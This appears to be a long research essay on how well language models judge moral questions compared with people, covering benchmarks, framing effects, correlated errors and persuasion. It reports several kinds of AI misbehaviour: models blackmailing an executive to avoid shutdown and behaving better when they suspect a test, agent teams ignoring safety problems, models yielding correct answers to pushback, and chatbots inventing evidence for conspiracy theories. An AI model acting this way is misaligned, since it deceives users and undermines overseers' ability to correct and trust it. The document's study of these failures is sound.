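In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) marked models on their reasons. They recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 for each dilemma. In one dilemma, an AI tutor at a chess academy notices that the academy's best students have come to depend on its suggestions. An answer gets credit for considering that students who stop thinking for themselves will do worse in tournaments. The experts weighted each criterion from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a serious fault. An answer that includes every good point and avoids every fault scores 100.

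The researchers tested 14 models from 2025 on half of the dilemmas. The models' final answers scored 72 on average. They met 85% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 65% of those about explaining how competing considerations bear on each other. Larger models weren't reliably better. For example, GPT-5-mini scored 75.6, while GPT-5 scored 73.2.

The experts' own answers scored lower than 72. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, the researchers had two groups of experts write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, arguing for opposite conclusions. These averaged 53 and 55. Most of the models wrote more than 500 words, which gave them more chances to meet a criterion, but Claude Sonnet 4's answers were shorter, at about 2,000 characters, and scored 63. If both sets of scores are on the same scale, as the paper implies, the models did better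 than trained philosophers on criteria written by trained philosophers. Thirty dilemmas are too few to give this comparison much weight, but it is a reason not to treat 72 as a failure.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that scores like these understate what models know, because no single answer mentions every relevant point. They gave models the same task as the philosophers, which was to write the marking criteria, and asked an AI judge how many of the philosophers' points the models' criteria covered. The results for 100 dilemmas were:

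| Model | Score of its answers | Philosophers' points covered by its criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |

The last four are small models, and Mistral 7B dates from 2023, yet its list covered more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of what matters in these cases. They may be right, but the task may also be easy. They asked for 20 or more criteria that most good answers would meet, and such a list would probably include something like "considers everyone affected", which a lenient judge could match to many more specific points. A simple control would compare the philosophers' criteria with a model's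 list for a different dilemma. If a list about chess tutoring covered 60% of the points about a student's dog, general phrases would explain most of the 89%.

Zhu and Lazar also think many of the philosophers' criteria are too demanding. In one case, a student wants to keep a German shepherd at college. A philosopher's criterion required an honest assessment of whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for the dog, and GPT-5.4's answer failed it. The same answer passed a criterion written by GPT-5.4, which required only that the answer consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit him. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers met the philosophers' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4%.

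GPT-5.4 then rewrote the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that it judged too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Much of this rise was inevitable because broader criteria are easier to meet. For example, one original criterion gave credit for noticing that habitually ignoring a therapist's advice could set a bad precedent. The new version gives credit for addressing the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating, which almost any answer would do. Two small models met 54% of these criteria before the rewrite and 94% after. Nearly every model now passes, so the test can't be used to distinguish good moral advisers from mediocre ones.

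Another weakness is the heavy use of AI judges, although marking by AI isn't necessarily worse than marking by people. When Chiu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-oss-120b, it agreed with an expert's marks slightly better than a second expert did. Zhu and Lazar used the same judge to measure coverage, but they used GPT-5.4 to decide which points appeared only in the philosophers' criteria and which only in the models'. Of the 11 models they compared, GPT-5.4 was credited with the most points that the philosophers had missed. This could be due to favouritism or to GPT-5.4's unusually long lists. Three AI judges from different companies agreed that the philosophers' criteria were the least general, but models may share a preference for the way models write.

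Overall, the models' criteria had 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers' did. Nearly half of these extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting concrete steps or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. On consequences and harms, the two sides had about the same number of unique points. In a dilemma about whether a journalist should write a tribute to a band whose singer faces allegations of misconduct, the philosopher and GPT-5.4 each made a good point. The philosopher noticed that the other members might be blameless, and GPT-5.4 noticed that the journalist, a lifelong fan, had a conflict of interest.

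The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that models can list most of the relevant considerations when someone asks for them. But the car buyer asks for advice rather than a list, and the advice may leave some considerations out. A model may also list a consideration but give it the wrong weight. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't show whether a model's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists.

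Ordinary readers also rate chatbots' moral advice highly. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) showed Americans moral advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Since developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, these ratings are better evidence that GPT-4o's advice was convincing than that it was good.

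### How easily a verdict changes

Someone who judges a case by its moral reasons shouldn't change their verdict when only the wording changes. In experiments reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), language models often contradicted themselves by answering "no" to both of two opposite wordings of the same choice. 404 Media illustrates the problem with a person on an important call whose roommate is having a serious problem. It would be contradictory to answer "no" to both "Should she leave the call to help?" and "Should she stay on the call rather than help?"

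*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes studies that are especially useful because people and models judged the same cases. In the first, 285 Americans and four models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that pitted self-interest against the good of a group. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people. They also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A second study, with 474 new participants, used several logically equivalent versions of each dilemma. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The same happened with everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

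The biases seem to come from post-training. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 before and after it was trained to be a chatbot, and only the chatbot was strongly biased. A plausible explanation is that people who rate a chatbot's answers one at a time would never notice that it had said "no" to both versions of a question.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested why models contradict themselves in this way. A model might avoid the word "no" or "yes", choose whichever option comes last, or tend to reject proposals. To separate these effects, Huang independently varied the wording, order and labels of the options in 1.35 million trials with ten newer models on 20 dilemmas. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91, with 0.70 due to the word "no" and 0.21 due to the position of the options.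 GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, seemed almost unbiased on the usual test, but with neutral labels such as A and B it showed a bias of 0.42 toward approving proposals.

But the models' underlying moral views were fairly stable. When Huang had them rate how acceptable each course of action was, they ranked the dilemmas in much the same order whatever the scale or wording. Their free-text decisions also mostly matched these ratings (median correlation 0.87). This suggests that a yes-or-no question is a poor way to find out what a model would advise, and that some of the inconsistency in earlier studies came from the question format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences didn't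 hold up.

Real requests for advice are longer and messier than these dilemmas. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from early 2025 in which Reddit users described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. A different model first rewrote the posts in ways meant to keep the conflict the same. The four models, released between 2024 and April 2025, then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other person, both or neither.

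| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short remark meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| The point of view or style of the narration | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| Nobody asked for a verdict, and a classifier inferred one | 55.0% |

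For comparison, when the researchers gave a model the same post three times, at least one verdict differed about 8% of the time. The trivial edits therefore made no detectable difference, which counts in the models' favour. Most of the changes happened in close cases. The rewritten posts changed a model's verdict 9% of the time when it had first blamed only the other person, and 54% of the time when it had blamed nobody.

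In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea when caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. If the models were simply siding with him, their verdicts would have moved the other way. In general, self-justification made the models blame narrators slightly more often. A human reader might react the same way to a man who seems so sure of himself.

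Some of the changes may be reasonable for a similar reason. A story told in the third person loses the narrator's own voice, which can be evidence of how he behaved. No people judged the rewritten posts, so the study can't show whether people would have changed their minds less often. Verdicts that change when the instructions are moved are harder to defend, because where the instructions appear has nothing to do with the conflict. Four models built to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied the instructions.

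The models blamed the narrator less often when they weren't asked for a verdict, and this is the result most relevant to everyday advice. With the usual instructions, they blamed the narrator 38% of the time. When they received only the story, this fell to 9%, and they mostly offered sympathy and practical suggestions. Two people who classified a sample of these replies agreed only 66% of the time, so the 55% in the table is rough, but a fourfold drop is too large to dismiss. A buyer who tells a chatbot her story is probably less likely to hear that she is in the wrong if she doesn't ask.

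In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short, emotional but irrelevant stories before moral questions. A model might read about a foul smell and then choose between helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring him. After unpleasant stories, Llama-3.2-3B's average probability of choosing the moral option in clear-cut cases like this fell by 30 percentage points. In another test, Gemma-3-4B became 48 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong.

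The 30-point fall is the difference between reading an unpleasant story and reading no story at all. Compared with a neutral story, such as one about getting ready for work, unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from the extra text, not its emotional content. Three of the four models were also very small, and the effects were consistently weaker in the fourth, GPT-4.1. The study shows that unrelated text easily changes small models' answers, but it doesn't show that a bad smell would stop a leading model of late 2026 from helping an injured man.

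### Right answers for the right reasons

Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* that passing all these tests, with acceptable verdicts that stayed the same however the question was phrased, wouldn't establish that a chatbot was morally competent. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that had seen thousands of discussions of broken promises could reproduce their usual conclusion. It would perform well until it met a case that resembled the familiar ones but differed in a morally relevant way.

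Haas and colleagues therefore propose testing models on cases that are unlikely to appear in the training text. In one example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A competent judge might worry about the man being both the child's biological father and its grandfather. A model that brought up incest would be reacting to a superficial resemblance, since nobody in the case has sex with a relative. Haas and colleagues also want to test whether a model's verdict changes when a relevant detail changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. They add that a chatbot used around the world needs to recognise the range of reasonable moral views, which a test with a single answer key can't measure.

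Aaron Snoswell, Daniel Kilov and Seth Lazar make a similar case in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026). In an earlier study with two colleagues, they compared six models with untrained people and professional philosophers. On standard dilemmas, which point out what is morally important, the models generally did better than the untrained people. But when the researchers buried the important facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. This suggests that dilemmas written for tests make moral judgment easier for models by leaving out irrelevant details, which the car buyer's own account of her problem would include.

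Lazar also co-wrote the optimistic reanalysis of MoReBench, and the two positions are compatible. A model may identify the considerations that matter in a well-written dilemma but miss them in a rambling story, or identify them without basing its verdict on them. Researchers have also found directions for fairness and loyalty in models' activations, but a model could have these without basing its verdicts on them.

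Requiring a judge to have the right reasons can set a standard that people don't meet either. Someone who returns a lost wallet may do so from habit, and her explanation afterwards may be as unreliable as the stocking shoppers' explanations were. The requirement is easier to defend if its purpose is to predict how a judge will do in new cases. The proposed tests measure performance in new cases directly, and they could be given to people as well, without settling whether a judge with nothing at stake can hold a moral view.

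### How stable and sound people's moral judgements are

People were more consistent than models in Cheung and colleagues' studies, but other experiments have found human moral judgement less steady, even among experts. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one well-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you act. In one case you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other you can push someone in front of it. People who consider the pushing case first tend to be less willing to divert the trolley.

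The order of the cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general principles they later endorsed, such as that causing harm as a means to an end is worse than causing it as a side effect. Some of them may therefore have adopted a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or among those the researchers had made stop and think. A test that scores AI against expert opinion is subject to the same instability unless it averages over many experts and varies the order of the cases.

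People could judge consistently and still be wrong. Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our own society is probably doing something terribly wrong without recognising it. His first argument is that nearly every past society accepted practices that now seem monstrous, such as slavery, while most of its members thought they were decent people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to get everything right.

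His other argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It can be mistaken about who counts morally, what harms them, or who is responsible for preventing that harm. Suppose each of 15 present practices has only a 5% chance of being a grave wrong. If these chances are independent, the chance that none of them is a grave wrong is 0.95^15, or about 46%. The numbers are invented and the chances surely aren't independent, but someone would have to be extremely confident about each practice to be confident that none of them is a grave wrong.

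Learning from past wrongs may not put us at less risk than the historical record suggests, because past societies could also have claimed to have learned from theirs. Williams concludes that we should put more effort into finding out what we are getting wrong and keep our institutions flexible enough to change. His argument also limits what a high score on a moral test can mean, since in a slave-owning society in 1800, a model would have scored well by matching majority opinion.

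### Saying what is right and doing it

In many of the worst human failures, people know what is right but don't do it. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, a man in a laboratory coat told volunteers to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, and the other man was working with the experimenter. In the version that Milgram published in 1963, 26 of the 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the highest level, 450 volts. Many sweated, trembled and protested. When Milgram described the procedure to other people, all of them predicted that they would stop before the end.

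Jerry Burger partly replicated Milgram's experiment in 2009. To protect his participants, he stopped at 150 volts, when the other man first demands to be let out. Most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone on to the end. In Burger's study, 28 of 40 participants were willing to go on, compared with 33 of 40 in the version he copied. Burger had screened out people who might find the procedure too distressing, so his sample wasn't typical, but the result suggests that people in 2009 weren't much more likely to refuse than people in Milgram's time.

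The psychologist Gina Perry studied recordings and other records of the experiments and found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people to continue, and that many participants doubted the shocks were real. In a 2020 reanalysis, she and her colleagues found that participants who believed the man was in pain were more likely to stop. The 65% figure therefore overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger on request.

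Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants carried on because they believed in the study's scientific purpose, not because they were blindly obeying. In Burger's replication, nobody continued after the experimenter told them they had no other choice, which fits this explanation better than simple obedience. If Haslam and Reicher are right, some participants not only failed to do what was right but also failed to see it. The distress of others suggests that they thought they should stop.

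Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors in a study published in 2014. About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists and 45% of the professors outside philosophy had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which wasn't a statistically clear difference. The ethicists didn't behave noticeably better in other respects either, such as answering students' emails. A replication in German-speaking countries found much the same on most questions, although the ethicists there did report eating less meat.

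Ethicists can still be good advisers without following their own advice, just as a doctor who smokes can be right that smoking causes cancer. The same goes for a chatbot that only gives advice. But a system that sends emails, spends money or runs a company's software has to take the right action as well as describe it.

Most tests of AI record only a model's answers, much as Milgram's survey recorded only what people thought they would do. A model's actions can be quite different from its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, concludes that the gap between knowing what is right and doing it widens sharply when models work autonomously. In simulated companies, models that did well on tests of moral judgement sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or others put pressure on them.

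The best-known example is an experiment that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. They gave models control of a fictional company's email and let them discover that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, so recognising a wrong didn't reliably prevent them from committing it. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few alternatives, so the rates can't be used to predict how often models would behave like this in an ordinary office.

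*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a way to measure the gap between what a model judges to be right and what it does. The researchers ask a model what would be right for someone else to do in a scenario, then put the model in the same situation as an agent and record its actions. Nobody needs to know what is right, because the test compares the model's actions with its own judgments. But a model that had terrible values and always acted on them would have no gap, so the measure can only supplement tests of what the model judges to be right.

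The paper concludes that post-training determines whether models act on their own moral judgement. It draws on earlier research suggesting that models acquire a broad understanding of morality in pretraining, while post-training adds a thin control that governs refusals and responds only to a narrow range of harms. Such a model might refuse to explain how to make a weapon but agree to betray a confidence, even though it would describe both as wrong if asked. If so, developers could work specifically on getting the model to apply the moral knowledge it already has when it decides whether to refuse.

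A model's behaviour in an experiment may depend on whether it believes the situation is real, a problem that Milgram's critics would recognise. Lynch and colleagues ran a version of the blackmail scenario in which Claude Opus 4 considered whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of trials where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. A model that recognises tests may therefore look better behaved than it is. Milgram's participants, by contrast, seem to have been more willing to give shocks if they doubted the shocks were real, which would have made people look worse than they are.

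## Whether equal error rates make equally reliable judges

Suppose a benefits agency tests an AI system and an experienced caseworker on the same claims, and each gets 20% wrong. On the middle version of the parity argument, their error rates give the agency no reason to prefer either one. But judges with the same error rate can still differ in which claims they get wrong, how easily anyone notices the errors, how many people a single fault affects, and what the agency can do about it afterwards.

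### When several judges make the same mistake

People often compensate for a judge's unreliability by consulting several judges. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes one, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If all three always make mistakes on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge. If their errors are independent on half of the questions and always coincide on the other half, the majority is right (89.6 + 80)/2 = 84.8% of the time.

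| The judges' errors | Majority right | All three wrong | Unanimous answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 89.6% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Shared on half of the questions | 84.8% | 10.4% | 86.3% |
| Always shared | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

The last column shows that agreement is weaker evidence of truth when judges are not independent. Three independent judges who agree are almost certainly right, but if the judges are bound to give the same answer on half of the questions, about one unanimous answer in seven is wrong. This dependence also limits the benefit of adding judges. A majority of nine independent judges would be right 98% of the time, compared with 89% for nine judges with this dependence, and adding more of the dependent judges could never raise that above 90%.

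Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice exam questions. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, pairs drawn from 71 models picked the same option an average of 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

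Some of this agreement arises because wrong options aren't equally tempting, so even two students who had never met would pick the same one more than a third of the time when both were wrong. And if the answer key contains mistakes, the best models will be marked wrong together for giving the right answer. Neither point easily explains why Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Asking one of these models to check the other would have revealed almost nothing, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

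This measure shows how often two wrong models choose the same wrong answer, but not how often they are wrong at the same time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the second question. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

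When two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept the same 4% of false claims if their errors are independent, and 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36.

Pairing models from different developers did little to stop both from accepting the same false claims when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families. They used probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one kind of probe, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

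The formula shows why the gain is so small. The two models each accept 20% of false claims, and with a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 9.8%. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family would lower the correlation to 0.26 and the shared errors to 8.2%. Replacing it with a model that accepts only 10% of false claims would lower the shared errors to 6.3%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36. When a second model is used as a checker, its accuracy therefore matters more than who made it. Errors also overlap in larger panels. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

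People's errors are correlated too. In the 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink" and used it to explain why President Kennedy's advisers supported the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, even though some privately doubted it. A group can guard against this by collecting everyone's opinion before the discussion starts, but that won't remove a prejudice its members already share. If every caseworker distrusts claimants with a foreign accent, their separate opinions will all reflect that distrust.

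It is hard to say whether people's errors overlap less than models' errors, because few studies have compared them directly. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did, but giving similar creative answers doesn't necessarily mean making similar mistakes. The sentencing studies give some reason to think people are more independent, since judges often disagreed about the same defendant. This noise is bad for a defendant who gets only one judge, but it also makes a second judge's opinion more useful.

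### Teams that check less than one agent would

Each member of a panel considers the whole question. If a company instead divides a job among several AI agents, a model's record when working alone can poorly predict how the team will do.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the scenario, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The models were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the first goal, would bring the average cost to $1,445. The models therefore had to decide how many deaths to accept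 to save money.

A team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, usually accepted more deaths than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. It was about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only about 1 and 5 points lower with two less capable models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, however, so the gap doesn't always grow with capability.

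Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. This evidence rests partly on another Claude model's labels of the agents' transcripts, which contain some errors.

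Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the job. Teams with both did about as well as single agents. Putting one coder in charge of safety worked well on its own with three of the five models, and the specification alone helped less consistently.

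Since the two goals conflict, someone who cared more about cost could prefer the team's software. But the team seems to have reached its trade-off partly because nobody was considering the system as a whole, and that is a bad way to decide how many missed patients to accept.

People behave similarly in groups. In an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Before the victim's microphone cut out, 85% of those who thought only they could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. First-aid courses teach people to point at one bystander and tell that person to call an ambulance, a remedy much like the safety lead. An agency should therefore expect this problem whether it divides a decision among people or AI agents.

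### Whether anyone notices

An error does much less harm when someone spots it than when she believes it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people resist a chatbot that argues for something false. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that had been instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

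In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o was also about equally persuasive in both directions. In both experiments, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o invented evidence for it.

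The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the theory debunked moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. After a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted its own false claims, people believed the theories less than they had at the start, and the person worried about aircraft ended at 10%. But they had this conversation straight after the first and learned in it that the chatbot had misled them, which doesn't normally happen to someone who has received a wrong answer.

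In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by about 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing for one. One reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote a theory, it could still mislead by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion, so a user who checked every fact would have found no errors.

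These experiments show that a false argument can feel at least as strong to a reader as a true one. But the chatbots had instructions to mislead, and the participants already half believed the theories, so the experiments don't show how often users miss ordinary mistakes. They also included no human persuaders for comparison.

Style can also hide ordinary mistakes. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which 477 people thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each asked it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more credible people found it. A small warning icon didn't lower their trust. Nearly half of the people given a button to check the answer clicked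 it, and only they trusted the chatbot less. Some of them may have been more doubtful to begin with.

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a similar result, that people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) also found that a chatbot's warmth made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Some people always checked and others never did, so the second group would be no safer if a mistake were easy to look up.

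Fluent people mislead in the same way. In the early 1970s, Donald Naftulin and colleagues coached an actor to lecture mental health professionals and educators on mathematical game theory, a subject he knew nothing about. He filled the talk with contradictions and invented words, and his audiences rated it favourably.

Still, fluency is probably better evidence of knowledge in a person than in a chatbot, though listeners treat it as a sign of knowledge in both. Most people struggle to talk smoothly for long about something they don't know, which is why the actor needed coaching. A language model can write as smoothly about a car it knows nothing about as about one whose records it has found.

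### One fault, many people

If a thousand caseworkers together decide 100,000 claims, an AI system decides the same number, and both are wrong 20% of the time, both make about 20,000 mistakes, but those mistakes affect people differently. If one caseworker wrongly refuses a claimant and she applies again, a second caseworker has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing her too, assuming the caseworkers' errors are independent. If the AI system wrongly refused her because it misreads a certain kind of medical letter, it will probably refuse her again, along with everyone else who has such a letter.

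Kim and colleagues simulated a version of this in hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Every firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. If all 20 used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a model at random from the set in the study, about 20% of applicants still got none, because the models tended to rank the same people highly.

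Not all of that 20% is error, since good judges would also all reject someone who couldn't do the job. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that applicants may benefit on average when firms agree, because those with several offers can choose the job they prefer. That average benefit doesn't help a qualified applicant whom every firm rejects for the same bad reason.

People can also deliberately search for a model's faults. A man who tries to talk a caseworker into approving a false claim gets one attempt, and she may report him. Even if he succeeds, he learns little about how to fool her colleagues. If he can run the agency's model on his own computer, he can try ten thousand wordings in private, and a wording that works will probably work on every copy of the model.

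Models sometimes abandon correct answers when a user simply disputes them. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London for which researchers disputed 15 models' correct answers to climate questions. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, usually at the first objection. Illingworth then tried similar pressure in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only one of the three gave way, so the weakness varies between products. Models can also resist some deliberate campaigns. In NPR's test, chatbots debunked most of the state propaganda that the testers asked about.

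Human errors can spread just as widely through books, newspapers and professional training. For nearly half a century, childcare experts advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a systematic review of the evidence available in 1970 would have shown the risk and might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the United Kingdom. The errors of the parents and doctors who followed this advice were not independent, because they came from the same source.

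People may also slow the spread of a chatbot's errors, because they seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, at least when their names are attached. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to one of four newer models. After a model argued against a theory, the percentage of people who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for a theory, that percentage rose by about 9 points, although both models had substantially changed people's private beliefs.

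### Putting mistakes right

A model is much easier to test than a person. A caseworker who decides 40 claims a month takes about two years to decide a thousand, while a model could do it in an afternoon and then decide the same thousand again after an update. A person retested on the same claims might remember them. A tester still has to repeat each case to tell a real improvement from luck, because a model's answers can vary by chance. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT each question ten times, and for several questions it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

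Once a developer has found a fault in a model, one change can fix it for every user. A single added instruction made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and a developer could add that instruction to every copy on the same day. Even without it, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories researchers asked it to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. An agency that wants to change how a thousand caseworkers treat medical letters has to retrain them, and some will forget or disagree. But a harmful change to a model spreads just as quickly, and an agency that rents the model may not know the developer has changed it.

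Cross-examination works better on people than on models in some ways. At a tribunal, a lawyer can ask the caseworker what she saw that isn't in the file, show her new evidence and check whether her account is consistent. Her stated reasons may be partly invented, like those of the stocking shoppers, but the lawyer can compare them with what other witnesses remember. When a model changes its answer under questioning, it may have corrected an error or given way to pressure, as the 15 models did on climate questions. But a tester, unlike a lawyer, can restart the conversation and ask again with one fact changed, as many times as she likes, without the model remembering the previous attempts.

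The threat of a sanction gives a caseworker a reason to read the file carefully, but it can't prevent mistakes she doesn't know she is making. The agency can also move her to other work, replace her or have a colleague review her past decisions. If a model makes the decisions, the threat has to be directed at the agency or the developer, and each can blame the other unless their contract or the law settles who is responsible for a wrongful refusal.

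Even where people are responsible, institutions don't always use their power to correct mistakes. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices of offences such as theft and false accounting, relying on data from Horizon, an accounting system that could show money missing when none was. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having trouble. Managers and prosecutors could have been questioned or dismissed, yet the convictions continued for years. One faulty system had harmed people in many towns, but each court saw only its own defendant, and a record of errors is useful only if someone compares the cases.

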